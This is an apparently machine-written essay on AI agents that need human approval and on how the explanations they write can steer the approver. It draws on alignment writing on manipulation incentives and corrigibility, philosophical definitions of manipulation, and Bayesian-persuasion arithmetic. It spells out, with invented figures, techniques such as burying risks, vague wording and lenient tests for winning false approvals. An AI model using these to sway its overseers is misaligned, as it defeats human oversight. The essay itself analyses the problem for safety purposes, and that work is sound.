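# Should an AI optimize the explanations it gives a human who must approve its actions?

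## When an AI must explain an action before a human approves it

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as editing files, running commands, sending messages and spending money. Many agents must get approval from a person, the approver, before taking certain actions. The explanation is everything the AI tells the approver about the proposed action, the reasons for it and its likely effects. Because the AI normally writes the explanation, it determines much of what the approver knows when deciding, and it can often choose among several true explanations. Whether it may choose the one most likely to win approval is a question in AI safety that also draws on the philosophy of manipulation, the economics of disclosure and experiments on human judgement.

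### The approval step

The AI receives a task and forms a plan. When it reaches an action that needs permission, it pauses and writes an explanation. The approver reads the explanation, perhaps asks a question or two, and answers yes or no. The AI then acts if the answer is yes, and otherwise stops or proposes another plan. Of the safeguards that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys, this approval step is the only one that pauses the agent so that a human can decide. The designer has to settle six things, including how much the approver sees during the pause.

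Agents do not ask for approval of every action, because people who see too many prompts start clicking yes by reflex. But an agent that asks too rarely can do irreversible damage. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common compromise, which is to block dangerous actions, allow low-risk ones, and send the rest to a human, based on whether an action can be undone and how much harm a mistake would do. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), for example, describes a platform where coding agents run scientific workflows. The agents can freely read logs and edit files inside the user's own project, but they must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because such a write could change the agent's own permission settings.

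The approver plays a small part in the work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists five user roles in order of increasing agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. By the time the AI asks for approval, it has usually done most of the work, including most of the thinking about what could go wrong. The approver has less time than the AI spent on the plan, and often knows less about the system the plan affects.

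Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about such requests and then surveyed 115. The practitioners based their understanding of an agent mainly on what they could see, such as its outputs, file changes, logs and written reasoning, and were much less sure what it did out of view. How closely they looked depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. A programmer who can read the changed files has some evidence besides the AI's own account, but a manager who cannot read code may have none.

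Follow-up questions are a limited check on an AI's explanation because the AI also writes the answers. In *Safe plan identification and verification* (2016), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked that the user be able to confirm through further questions that a plan is acceptable. But the full reasons for an action can be too long for a person to use. Yudkowsky gave an example in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, part of an early exchange about AI systems that only give advice. If you asked the chess computer Deep Blue why you should move a pawn, the full answer would be a search tree with billions of branches. Someone has to reduce such an answer to a few sentences, and when an AI needs a human's approval, the AI itself usually does this.

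### A database change, with invented figures

An online shop uses a software agent to maintain its systems. The agent proposes a change to the orders database that will make the checkout faster. The change has a 1 in 20 chance of destroying a day's orders, and it can be reversed only within the first hour. An operations manager with a queue of other requests and no training in databases must decide whether to approve it.

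The agent could send any of four explanations, each containing only true statements. All the numbers are made up.

| Explanation | Approvers who say yes (invented) |
|---|---|
| Opens with the faster checkout and gives the risk near the end | 95% |
| Calls the change routine maintenance, which it is, and adds little | 90% |
| Runs to twelve pages, with the risk on page nine | 85% |
| Opens with the risk and the one-hour limit | 60% |

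Explanation selection is choosing one of these explanations, including what it leaves out, stresses and puts first. Approval-seeking selection is choosing one because it makes approval more likely, and here it leads to the top row. Over a hundred such requests, the shop would go ahead 95 times instead of 60 and lose on average nearly five days of orders instead of three. The top and bottom rows contain the same facts about the database, so if a manager would approve one and reject the other, the order of the facts influenced at least one of those answers.

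The 60% figure is not necessarily the right one. A reader who sees the danger first may overrate it, and a checkout that is permanently faster for every customer might well be worth a 1 in 20 chance of one lost day. A low approval rate doesn't prove that an explanation is good. Only experiments can show how much the wording changes real approvers' decisions.

### Where the optimization comes from

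Optimizing here means searching among options and keeping the ones that score best on some measure. Suppose the agent sends the explanation that opens with speed. The model may have planned this by drafting several versions, predicting how this manager would answer each one, and sending the one most likely to get approval. Such planning involves something like intent, since the model picks the text for its expected effect on the manager.

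Training can produce the same text without any such prediction. Developers often train models by rewarding outputs that people approve of, and each round makes similar outputs a little more likely. If people more often approved explanations that put the risk near the end, the model will learn to put it there, through something closer to habit than strategy.

Explanations can also be optimized for approval without the model learning anything. A product team might test four templates on a few thousand requests and keep the one that gets the most approvals, intending only to make the process easier for customers. The model then fills in the template but has no part in choosing it.

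*Algorithms of deception*, an essay on how reports mislead, describes a "perfectly sincere" reporter who uses one word for two different outcomes, so that a listener cannot tell which is common and which is rare. The essay suggests setting aside the mysteries of mind and studying deception as cause and effect, by asking how a reporting process changes the listener's picture of the world. The phrase "routine maintenance" can mislead in the same way, because it covers both harmless weekly jobs and a change that nobody can reverse after an hour. A manager who reads it cannot tell which one they are being asked to approve, whether the model chose the phrase deliberately, picked it up in training or found it in a template.

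So a check for bad intent will miss a lot. Reading the model's reasoning might expose a plan to win the manager over, but it wouldn't reveal anything about a template that someone else chose last spring. The sources also reinforce each other, because approvals won with a well-tested template can become training data for the next model.

### Why a goal that needs a yes gives a reason to influence the approver

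The best-known argument about the planning case comes from Yudkowsky. *User manipulation* considers an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least roughly as capable as people across most kinds of task. It argues that if any steps toward an AGI's goal involve its programmers or users, then by default the AGI has an instrumental incentive to "optimize the programmers/users". An instrumental incentive is a reason to do something as a means to a goal, whether or not the agent also values it for its own sake.

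A little arithmetic shows why the approval step falls under this argument. Let V be the value the agent's goal assigns to a world where the change goes ahead, and W the value it assigns to a world where it does not. An explanation e that leads to a yes with probability P(yes | e) then has the expected value

W + P(yes | e) × (V − W).

The explanation affects this formula only through the probability of approval. So whenever V is larger than W, ranking explanations by how well they serve the goal gives the same order as ranking them by approval: 95, 90, 85, 60. An agent can rank them this way without any ill will towards the manager or any preference for falsehood, as long as its goal depends on the manager's decision and it has a fair idea of how the manager reacts to different wording.

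The formula also shows that the agent will tend to rearrange its explanation rather than make the change safer. Making the change safer, for example by first copying the day's orders elsewhere, could earn more approvals for the explanation that opens with the risk. But that takes work, and the agent can gain 35 points just by moving a paragraph.

Yudkowsky makes the same point in *User maximization* (2016) in terms of how designers specify the goal. If the quantity an AI maximizes depends on the user's response, the designers have told the AI to optimize the user, whether or not they meant to. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that maximizes the probability that it carries out the user's instructions can raise that probability by getting the user to give easier ones. An agent scored on the share of its proposed changes that are completed is in much the same position, because its score depends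 on the manager's approval.

*Programmer deception*, a related entry on the AI Alignment Forum, states that an AI is under pressure to deceive people when the best outcome it can reach while they believe something false scores higher by its goal than the best it can reach while they believe the truth. In the shop example, every sentence in the explanation is true, but a manager who reads "routine maintenance" and concludes that the shop can always reverse the change has acquired a false belief that makes approval more likely.

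The strength of the argument depends largely on whether the incentive arises "by default". It arises when a system chooses actions for their consequences and also models the people around it. A model that has only learned to imitate other change notes may do neither, though training and templates can still bias what it writes.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, offered a different reason for optimism in *Corrigibility* (2017). He had in mind an approval-directed agent, which picks its actions by predicting how happy an overseer would be with each. If such an agent considers an action precisely because it is manipulative, Christiano argued, it should have little trouble predicting that the overseer will object, because recognizing that someone is being misled is easier than inventing the deception. In the discussion attached to *Task-directed AGI* on the AI alignment wiki Arbital,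 Yudkowsky worried that a strong search would find an extreme proposal that people really would approve, by mistake, and that would kill them.

Whether Christiano's reply works for explanations depends largely on what the overseer is judging. If someone asked the shop manager whether the agent may say "routine maintenance" because that phrase gets more approvals, the manager would probably say no. The reply works if the agent predicts that answer and heeds it. Ordinarily, though, nobody asks the manager that question. The manager judges the database change from the agent's description of it, and an agent that predicts this judgement has reason to use the phrase.

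Yudkowsky's *User querying*, also known as "Querying the AGI user", lists what can go wrong when an AI checks a doubtful action with a person. Before it explains anything, the AI has to decide which actions to raise. If it flags too many, the truly bad one may not be among the thousand that the user has time to check. The user may also fail to recognize a bad action. An agent that learns to avoid whatever people have rejected can end up, "emergently or deliberately", proposing bad actions of a kind that people fail to reject. The AI's goals in communicating may also "risk optimizing the user". If the user can't understand the reasons at all, they can only trust the AI blindly, and the entry concludes that the AI might as well not ask and not take the doubtful action.

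### Corrigibility, and the question it leaves

Corrigibility is the property that would remove this worry. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the idea in *Corrigibility*, whose abstract calls an AI system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a ...", even though a rational agent has default incentives to resist. Broadly, a corrigible AI lets its overseers understand, correct and stop it. Arbital's *Corrigibility* adds that such an agent does not try to manipulate or deceive its operators or obscure its thought processes from them. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, say the AI should also volunteer its reasoning, uncertainties and possible flaws, and seek advice before irreversible decisions. The approval step is a small instance of corrigibility, because the manager can correct the agent by saying no. That correction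 loses its use if the agent can reliably talk the manager out of it.

A penalty for manipulation could be added to the AI's goal, but Arbital objects that an agent with a strong incentive to bring about some response will look for the nearest way to do so that does not trigger the penalty. In the shop example, if the agent is forbidden to open with the benefits, its best remaining explanation is "routine maintenance", which has a 90% chance of approval. If that phrase is also forbidden, the agent sends twelve pages, which have an 85% chance. Each rule lowers the chance of approval by five points and leaves the manager little better informed.

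Saying nothing would not solve the problem either, because an approver who knows nothing cannot correct anything. The agent has to inform the manager, and any way of doing so will affect the decision. As the twelve pages suggest, this includes choosing to explain everything. Arbital lists as an open problem how an AI can tell the user what it expects an action to do without directing a search for "maximally effective communication" at the user.

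*Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* describes several problems with changing the target of the search. An AI rewarded for the accuracy of what it tells people may favour predictions that come true because people hear them. In the paper's example, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that death is certain and near, because it predicts that the patient will then despair and die by suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. An AI rewarded for good results may say false things that lead people to what it counts as good, and one rewarded for the listener's happiness has a reason to promote drugs. Yudkowsky claimed that "describe the consequences to the user" is much harder to specify safely than it sounds, not that any one of these failures was certain. Removing approval from the score therefore leaves open what, if anything, an AI should optimize its explanations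 for when it needs a human's approval to act.

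## Telling explanation from manipulation

An obvious rule would let the shop's agent explain the database change but forbid it to manipulate the manager. Manipulation is wrongful influence on a person's decision, though philosophers disagree about what makes the influence wrongful. The rule helps only if somebody can tell explanation from manipulation, and Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that there is no clear line between them.

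### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong asked whether designers could specify "manipulation" for an AI without also specifying human values. He started from the incentive to influence people that Yudkowsky had described, and added that good intentions do not remove it. A friendly AI wants people to be happy, which gives it a reason to influence their states of mind too. Almost any design will have some incentive of this kind, so designers who want to forbid manipulation must say how it differs from explanation. Armstrong set out the difficulty of doing so in five steps.

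1. Anyone who explains something simplifies it. A well-meaning AI, especially one cleverer than its listener, will leave out irrelevant details and some arguably relevant ones, and will stress whatever helps the listener follow.
2. A skilled manipulator does the same things.
3. Truthfulness does not separate them. A manipulator can work with true statements alone and, by choosing their order, can even manipulate while telling the whole truth.
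4. The one difference that seems to remain is the result. After a good explanation, the listener understands the situation better.
5. Understanding is hard to measure, and rewarding an AI for it means rewarding the AI for producing a particular state of mind in a person.

The shop's invented approval rates illustrate the third step, since they change even when the agent only reorders the facts. The fifth step is less familiar because people usually object to the means of manipulation, such as trickery or pressure. But a reward for understanding depends only on the end state and lets the AI choose the means.

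Armstrong concluded that there is no boundary between manipulation and explanation. But extreme manipulation does differ from explanation, and designers can ban particular practices, which should help most with an AI of limited ability. Armstrong also suggested bringing the AI's values close to ours. An AI with similar values has less need to manipulate us, and when it does manipulate us, milder methods are enough.

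Lawyers face a similar problem. In *Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses a legal right not to be manipulated and warns that a general ban could easily be too vague or too broad. He would start with the worst practices, such as hiding terms and automatically enrolling people in programs that take their money and time. That seems sensible for companies, but the shop's agent would switch to manipulative practices that weren't on the list.

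### Replies to the argument

In the discussion that followed, one commenter pointed out that Armstrong had shown only that simple definitions of manipulation fail, and that it would take much more to show that no definition exists. The commenter wasn't sure whether a definition exists, and thought the word might cover several conflicting notions or need a definition too complex for anyone to grasp. The commenter also thought that improving someone's understanding isn't enough to rule out manipulation, because true information can improve their picture of the world and still lead them to a worse choice.

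Another commenter asked whether a teacher who wants a student to understand something is manipulating the student, as the fifth step seems to imply. Few people would call that manipulation. The commenter also doubted that understanding is so hard to measure, since teachers manage to measure it. Armstrong answered that some groups, especially religious ones, do regard secular schooling as indoctrination, so distinguishing education from indoctrination requires some of our own values. Understanding also tends to change what people care about. It often goes with a more individualist outlook and less respect for traditional practices. Armstrong mostly welcomed such changes but could see why others would object.

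This answer is more convincing for a school syllabus than for a database. One question would establish whether the manager knows that the shop cannot reverse the change after an hour. But whether a faster checkout is worth the risk is a matter of values, and Armstrong's worry does apply to that judgment.

The same commenter suggested borrowing a rule from computer security. A system can accept everything except known threats or reject everything except what is known to be safe, and the second policy is usually more secure. Likewise, designers might do better to define good explanation and forbid everything else than to list the bad kinds of influence. That would stop the agent from replacing one poor explanation with another, because "routine maintenance" and the twelve pages would both have to qualify as good explanations before the agent could send them. Armstrong thought explanation could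 be defined, but was not confident that a definition could exclude all manipulation.

A reply to the first two steps comes from a debate about nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a surgeon describing an operation. Some evidence suggests patients are more likely to agree if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die. The surgeon has to mention one figure first, and some defenders of nudges infer that choosing the order on purpose is harmless.

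The encyclopedia's counterexample is a man called Jones, who is riding a packed subway car to a job interview. He cannot avoid bumping into people, but he uses the crush to shove a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. That some bumping was inevitable does not excuse the shove. Similarly, an agent has to put some fact first, but that does not entitle it to put the speed first in order to get a yes. If that is right, explainers and manipulators may well do the same things, as Armstrong said, but for different reasons.

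### Four messages for testing a definition

Most philosophers who write about manipulation have looked for the difference in what the influencer intends, what the other person can notice, or how the influence works on their thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a significant minority think manipulation is too varied for any general definition. This section discusses four of the proposed definitions, using as examples four invented messages that the shop's agent might send. Every statement in the messages is true.

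- **Chosen order.** The agent opens with the faster checkout and puts the risk near the end.
- **Vivid story.** The agent asks for money to copy the day's orders elsewhere before the change. It describes another shop that lost a day's orders, whose owner spent a week on the phone to angry customers.
- **Open persuasion.** The agent writes that it wants a yes and has composed the message to get one. It adds that the developers have worked on the change for months and that a no would crush them.
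- **Tested wording.** The message calls the change "routine maintenance" because a product team tried several phrases and kept the one that won the most approvals.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence. According to Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2021), they consider an influence hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. Strictly speaking, they count only successful attempts as manipulation.

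Susser and colleagues think people can allow for an influence they know about. Suppose you love martinis but shouldn't drink. In one of their examples, your friends parade martinis in front of you. You can see what they are doing, so whatever you choose, the choice is yours. In another, friends who know you worry about your weight agree to share articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them. You stay sober, and by your own standards you have chosen well. Susser and colleagues still call this manipulation, because you were carrying out someone else's plan without knowing there was one. The example matters for approvers because the friends say nothing false and have no bad motive.

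The main objection is that some manipulation is open. In a case Klenk takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father spends a whole weekend telling his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. In another case, from Moti Gorin, a worker competing for a promotion openly tries to get a rival, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again. Susser and colleagues reply that the targets in such cases are coerced if they cannot resist and merely given bad reasons if they can. This reply is consistent, but it means giving up a common use of the word "manipulation".

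Klenk has a further objection that seems harder to answer. If manipulation must stay hidden to count, then an agent that sends two managers the same message has manipulated the one who misses the buried risk but not the one who notices it. Whether the agent manipulated someone would depend on how alert that person was. Training managers to be suspicious would also look like a complete cure. And an agent could apparently avoid being called manipulative by stating its aims at the top, even if it left the risk on page nine.

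### Too little reflection

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an attempt to influence a choice manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage the chooser's ability to reflect and deliberate. Manipulation is therefore a matter of degree. Subliminal advertising is a clear case, a sign warning of deer on a remote road is clearly not one, and a vivid presentation of a particular mortgage's advantages falls somewhere between. Sunstein connects this to the common distinction in psychology between a fast, automatic System 1 and a slower, calculating System 2. Manipulators often target System 1 and try to bypass System 2.

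One of Sunstein's examples is close to what an agent might write. Officials tell people that their risk of death from heart disease will triple unless they act. This is true, but the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, and people who heard those figures might not be much concerned. Sunstein considers the choice of "triple" mildly manipulative, but adds that it might be justified if it saved enough lives. Describing an energy-saving scheme by what people lose without it, rather than what they gain with it, is probably not manipulative, because they can still work out the overall effect.

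The word "sufficiently" makes Sunstein's definition hard to apply. He needs it, because without it the definition would cover a friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice, or a graphic campaign against texting while driving. But it leaves open the main question of how much reflection an agent should prompt from a manager with forty other requests to get through. Sunstein accepts that the definition leaves this open and thinks it proper, which it may be for a person judging after the fact. A designer who has to turn the definition into a rule for an agent must choose a threshold, and that takes the sort of value judgement that Armstrong predicted.

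Barnhill (2016) also questioned whether the definition covers enough. Some reactions, such as an immediate liking for a food, properly involve no deliberation, and it seems possible to manipulate those too. Sunstein had already conceded in a footnote that such cases may lie outside the definition. Klenk objects that the definition also covers too much, since people often have good reasons for thoughts and feelings that they never reflect on.

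Sunstein offers a rule of thumb that suits the approval step. A justified feeling of betrayal, once the person learns the full story, is often the mark of manipulation. A manager who approved "routine maintenance" and then lost a day's orders would surely feel betrayed, but would have less reason to if they had read about the risk in the first line and accepted it.

### Leading someone astray

Noggle (1996) argues in *Manipulative Actions* that a manipulator tries to lead another person astray. He describes three "levers" in the mind, each with its own norms. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that bear on their situation. Desires should match what a person believes they have most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and make things stand out only as much as their relevance warrants. On this account, a person acts manipulatively when they try to move someone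 further from these norms.

This covers much more than lying. In *Othello*, Iago keeps pointing Othello to things that have no real bearing on whether Desdemona is faithful, and Noggle notes that such red herrings may be true. A manipulator can also give someone so much irrelevant information that they can't concentrate on what matters, which fairly describes the twelve-page explanation. Deliberately leaving out a relevant fact also counts. Noggle's example is a charity appeal that doesn't mention how much of the money goes to salaries.

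Being open about an influence does not keep it from being manipulative. Satan's offer to Christ, who was fasting in the wilderness, was manipulative although nothing about it was secret. Appealing to emotion does not by itself make an influence manipulative. Noggle says that you have not manipulated me if you describe starving children in vivid detail so that I give their suffering the weight you think it morally deserves.

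But people disagree about what is relevant and which emotions are appropriate, so Noggle judges an act by the influencer's own view of the norms. This keeps manipulation parallel with lying, since I lie if I assert what I do not believe, even if it turns out to be true. It also means that the influencer can always know whether the act was manipulative, and Noggle thinks it makes little sense to forbid something that people cannot tell they are doing.

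A drawback of Noggle's account is that a sincere influencer never manipulates anyone. The philosopher Gillian Brock asked him about an advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion and believes in it. Noggle accepted that such an advertiser does not manipulate, just as someone who honestly preaches that the earth is flat does not lie, though the advertising may be wrong for other reasons.

Noggle's definition leaves a serious gap for AI systems. Suppose training has convinced the agent that a faster checkout matters far more than the risk. It will then stress the speed in good faith, which is not manipulation by Noggle's definition. Noggle also admits that outsiders will rarely be able to tell whether someone is being manipulative, since they would have to know what the influencer believes, what the influencer thinks appropriate for the other person, and what effect the influencer expects.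 Noggle therefore advises encouraging people to examine their own intentions. That advice is hard to adopt when the agent needs approval because nobody yet trusts its intentions.

### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk's own proposal is that someone acts manipulatively if they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be to do, think or feel it. The manipulator need not hide anything, say anything false or wish the other person harm. It is enough that they would have used the method even if it had revealed no such reasons.

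Klenk applies this to Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users reminders. The reminders are manipulative if the designers chose them to increase use of the app, even if users learn something from them, but not if the designers chose them to show people why they might want to meditate now. The same test applies to the product team and its template. The team kept "routine maintenance" even though the phrase tells managers almost nothing about whether to approve, so the team apparently didn't choose it to inform them.

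The obvious objection to Klenk's account is that it counts far too much as manipulation. Most sellers do not care whether an advertisement reveals a buyer's reasons, and parents often choose whatever will get a small child into a coat. Klenk accepts this but denies that it is a problem, because he treats manipulation as a neutral category, some of which is permissible. That answer is coherent, but his definition only identifies careless influence, so a designer still needs another way to decide when such influence is wrong. In the approval step this may be fairly easy, since the manager is there to weigh the reasons, and a message written without regard to them defeats the purpose of asking.

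### How the definitions sort the four messages

None of these philosophers wrote about database changes, so the verdicts below come from applying their definitions to the shop.

| Message | Hidden influence | Sunstein | Noggle | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen order | Manipulative if the manager cannot easily see that the order affects them | Depends on whether a busy manager still weighs the risk | Manipulative if the agent itself rates the risk as more important than the layout suggests | Manipulative if the agent would use this order whatever reasons it revealed |
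| Vivid story | Not manipulative, since its purpose is plain | Borderline, and perhaps justified | Not manipulative if the agent judges that the alarm fits the risk | Not manipulative if the agent chose the story to show why a copy is worth the money |
| Open persuasion | Not manipulative | Possibly, since the announcement does not make the guilt any more reflective | Manipulative if the agent regards the developers' feelings as beside the point | Manipulative if the agent would use guilt whether or not it revealed a reason |
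| Tested wording | Unclear: the manager cannot see the influence, but perhaps nobody meant to hide it | Manipulative, since it gives the manager little to weigh | Not manipulative unless someone on the team thinks the phrase misleads | Manipulative |

Every entry for the first message is conditional, and the conditions are about things the message doesn't show: what the manager notices or weighs, how the agent rates the risk, and what else it would have been willing to send. So someone who reads only the message cannot tell whether it is explanation or manipulation, which is roughly what Armstrong claimed. Someone who could examine how the agent chose the message might be able to.

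The tested wording is the most important row for AI, because a definition that requires bad intent will exclude many explanations biased by training or a template. Klenk's definition applies to the template because the team aimed at approvals and did not care what the phrase revealed. Selecting explanations for approval also meets the definition whenever the likelihood of approval is the only thing anyone checks. But the definition still requires someone with an aim. If a phrase spread through a model's outputs because raters happened to like it, and no developer was aiming at approvals, it is unclear who the manipulator would be. Sunstein's definition has the same limit, because it also requires an intentional manipulator.

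### Byrnes on free will

Another possibility is that these definitions describe something that does not exist. Steven Byrnes works on the safety of AGI that would resemble the human brain. His *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) traces the everyday notion of manipulation to mistaken intuitions about free will.

When you watch someone drink coffee, you can't predict each movement of their hand, but you can predict that the coffee will end up in their mouth. Byrnes thinks people explain such patterns by positing a "wanting" inside the person, which they picture as having no earlier cause, and that they picture themselves the same way. On this view, saying that someone was manipulated means that their action traces back to another person's will instead of their own. If Bob deceives you about what a button does and you press it, people feel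 that the action came from Bob's will and that you were his instrument.

But wants do have causes. An empty stomach releases a hormone that makes you want lunch, and a good explanation also causes wants. Since every decision has causes, we cannot tell good influence from bad by looking for decisions that have none. Byrnes adds that the distinction makes less sense the better you can predict a person. A very capable AI would come to see people as one more system that responds to what happens to it, and a rule against "manipulation" might then stop constraining its plans.

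The everyday word "manipulation" also expresses disapproval. People tend to call influence they like counsel and influence they dislike manipulation, and Byrnes notes that those who become good at influencing others usually count their own influence as the acceptable kind. An AI that wants to avoid manipulation but wants something else more could likewise shift people's views bit by bit and classify all of it as helpful advice.

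Byrnes looks for a replacement and finds none that works:

- Designers could compare what a person wants after talking to the AI with what they would have wanted had it done nothing. But plain facts change what people want too, so this would penalize honest information.
- They could ask instead what the person would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. Byrnes thinks this worth considering, but does not know how to train an AI to care about it.
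- They could define agency as the pursuit of predictable ends by unpredictable means. A person whom an AI had brainwashed into loving paperclips, and who then pursued paperclips ingeniously, would still pass.
- They could let the AI learn which interactions people regard as good. People's judgement can itself drift under the AI's influence.

An AI with no stake in what people conclude would come closer to the intuition, but Byrnes doubts it could explain anything difficult. Byrnes concludes, as a guess, that manipulation has no "True Name", meaning an exact definition that an AI could not game.

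The history of the concept is weaker evidence for Byrnes's claim that manipulation depends on the idea of free will than the failed attempts to replace it. One commenter defined deception without mentioning free will, as one party telling another falsehoods or half-truths, so that the other predictably forms false beliefs and acts on them in a way that serves the first party's preferences. Byrnes answered that a particular example need not invoke free will, but that the idea affects how people think about the whole subject, and that the main case rested on the search for a better definition. Noggle's account, based on norms, and Klenk's, based on reasons, don't require an uncaused will either. Byrnes's criticism applies most to the hidden influence account, because Susser and colleagues explain the wrong of manipulation by who is really the author of the decision. Byrnes was also writing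 about brain-like AGI and declined to comment on language models, which are what people now ask to maintain databases.

Another commenter agreed that there is no sharp line but thought a rough one would be good enough. You could tell the AI not to influence you in any way you would consider manipulation, and to report doubtful cases so that you can decide. Someone replied that an AI with its own goal, such as a future full of pink ponies, would look for ways to change your mind that you would never consider manipulation. An outside observer might call the result severe manipulation even though you never objected.

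### Wentworth's reply

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied to Byrnes that an exact notion probably does exist, even if nobody can yet state it. He argued that capable minds solve large problems by splitting them into smaller ones. Suppose a mind does this with many copies of one general problem-solver, each working on its own subgoal. A copy could often do better at its subgoal by overwriting another copy's subgoal with its own, so that both work on it. If the copies did this freely, the mind could never finish anything complicated, so any general intelligence built this way must have some means of stopping its parts from manipulating each other. Wentworth expects that strong AGI is possible and will have found such a means, and he guesses that different minds would find the same one.

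Byrnes tested the idea with the example of someone who wants to look nice tonight and so needs to dry a wet sweater within ten minutes. The part of the mind in charge of drying sees that only the hottest setting will work, but that this would shrink the sweater, so it deletes the goal of looking nice. People do not do this. Byrnes's explanation is that the brain has no such separate parts. Someone focusing on the drying still has the larger goal in mind, much as someone looking at one corner of a painting is still aware of the rest. Wentworth replied that the drying part would have no reason to delete the other goal. It would take up more of the person's attention, and the other goal would suffer as a side effect. This does happen when people get so absorbed in a subtask that they forget its purpose. Byrnes agreed, but thought that people notice such failures later and learn from them.

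Another commenter argued that the puzzle remains even if the mind does one thing at a time. Someone who needs to buy food may tie a string round a finger as a reminder, but somehow does not consider making themselves vomit so as to be hungrier and buy more. Both are ways of influencing one's own later behaviour.

Wentworth called the argument frustratingly non-constructive, since it points to a notion of non-manipulation without describing it. It also depends on a view of intelligence that Byrnes and others dispute. The parts of one mind serve a larger goal, such as looking nice or getting fed, and that goal determines what counts as interference between them. The shop's agent and its manager may not share such a goal, so anyone applying the solution to two minds would first have to specify what replaces it.

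## Choosing which true facts to tell

Economists who study information design assume that two parties want different things, and work out how much one can gain by choosing what the other learns. This doesn't require a definition of manipulation. The field's best-known result is in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which showed that a sender can often sway a listener who reasons perfectly, hears nothing false and knows what the sender is trying to do.

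### A persuader who never lies

Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, such as which forensic tests to run, and must report whatever it finds. To apply the example's numbers to the shop, suppose that 30 of every 100 changes the agent proposes are good, meaning that a manager who knew all the facts would want them, and the other 70 are bad. The manager knows these proportions but not which changes are good, and approves any change that seems at least as likely to be good as bad. The agent wants the manager to approve every change.

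With no explanation, the manager refuses every change. If the agent discloses everything, the manager approves only the 30 good changes. But the agent can get more approvals by choosing a lenient test to run before it asks. Suppose every good change passes this test, and so do three in seven of the bad ones. Then 60 changes pass, 30 good and 30 bad, and the agent truthfully reports each result. The manager knows how lenient the test is, works out that each change that passed has an even chance of being good, and approves all 60.

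| What the manager learns | Approvals per 100 requests | Bad changes approved | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Everything | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Result of the lenient test | 60 | 30 | 70 |

Under the lenient test, the agent gets twice as many approvals as under full disclosure, but half of them are false approvals. A manager who studies every report therefore makes the same number of right decisions as one who refuses every request without reading the report.

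No other scheme can get more than 60 approvals, because the manager approves a group of changes only if at least half of them are good, and only 30 are good. In general, Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, requires only that the manager's beliefs after reading the reports average out to the belief they started with. Here 40 reports lower the probability that a change is good from 30% to zero and 60 raise it to 50%, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The agent puts its worst news in the reports on changes the manager refuses, where it loses no approvals, and makes the other reports just favorable enough for the manager to approve.

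If a share μ of the changes is good, and μ is below one half, the agent's best scheme gets a share 2μ of all changes approved, and the manager decides correctly 1 − μ of the time. An agent whose proposals are good 45% of the time could get 90% of them approved. It would get 45 bad changes approved in every 100 proposals, compared with 30 for an agent whose proposals are good 30% of the time, because the manager starts out closer to approving.

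The agent has told no lies, so a ban on false statements would not prevent this harm. The manager also knows about the test and the motive behind it, so the scheme would probably not count as hidden influence as Susser and colleagues define it. To prevent the harm, a designer has to control what the agent finds out and passes on, as well as whether it tells the truth.

### When the AI does better by telling everything

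An agent that cares only about approval is an extreme case. Suppose instead that its score gives weight w to getting a yes and weight 1 − w to the manager making the right decision. Let b be the share of all requests that are bad but get approved. The agent will want every good change approved, since that raises both parts of the score. Approvals then make up 0.3 + b of all requests and right decisions 1 − b, where b can be anything from 0 to 0.3. The score is

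w(0.3 + b) + (1 − w)(1 − b) = 1 − 0.7w + (2w − 1)b.

Only the last term depends on what the agent discloses. If w is below one half, every false approval lowers the score, so the agent does best with full disclosure (b = 0). If w is above one half, every false approval raises the score, so the agent does best with the lenient test. A developer who cuts the weight on approval from 0.9 to 0.6 therefore gets exactly the same explanations, while a further cut to 0.4 switches the agent to full disclosure. A real model is unlikely to switch so cleanly, but the calculation suggests that giving some weight to good decisions may not be enough to make an agent disclose everything.

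The even split assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose instead that a false approval is L times as bad as a false rejection. The manager should then approve a change only if the probability that it is good is at least L/(1 + L). If the agent's score weights mistakes the same way, the agent gains w and loses (1 − w)L from each false approval, so full disclosure is best whenever w is below L/(1 + L).

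If losing the orders is nine times as bad as missing an improvement, both thresholds rise to 0.9. The agent then discloses everything unless approval makes up more than 90% of its score, and even an agent scored only on approval can get only about 33 approvals in 100. If a wrong yes is only half as bad as a wrong no, both thresholds fall to one third, and the most persuasive scheme gets 90 approvals in 100. A developer can easily lose the benefit of high stakes by scoring decisions simply as right or wrong, because the agent's threshold then stays at one half however much the manager stands to lose.

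### What the approver has to know

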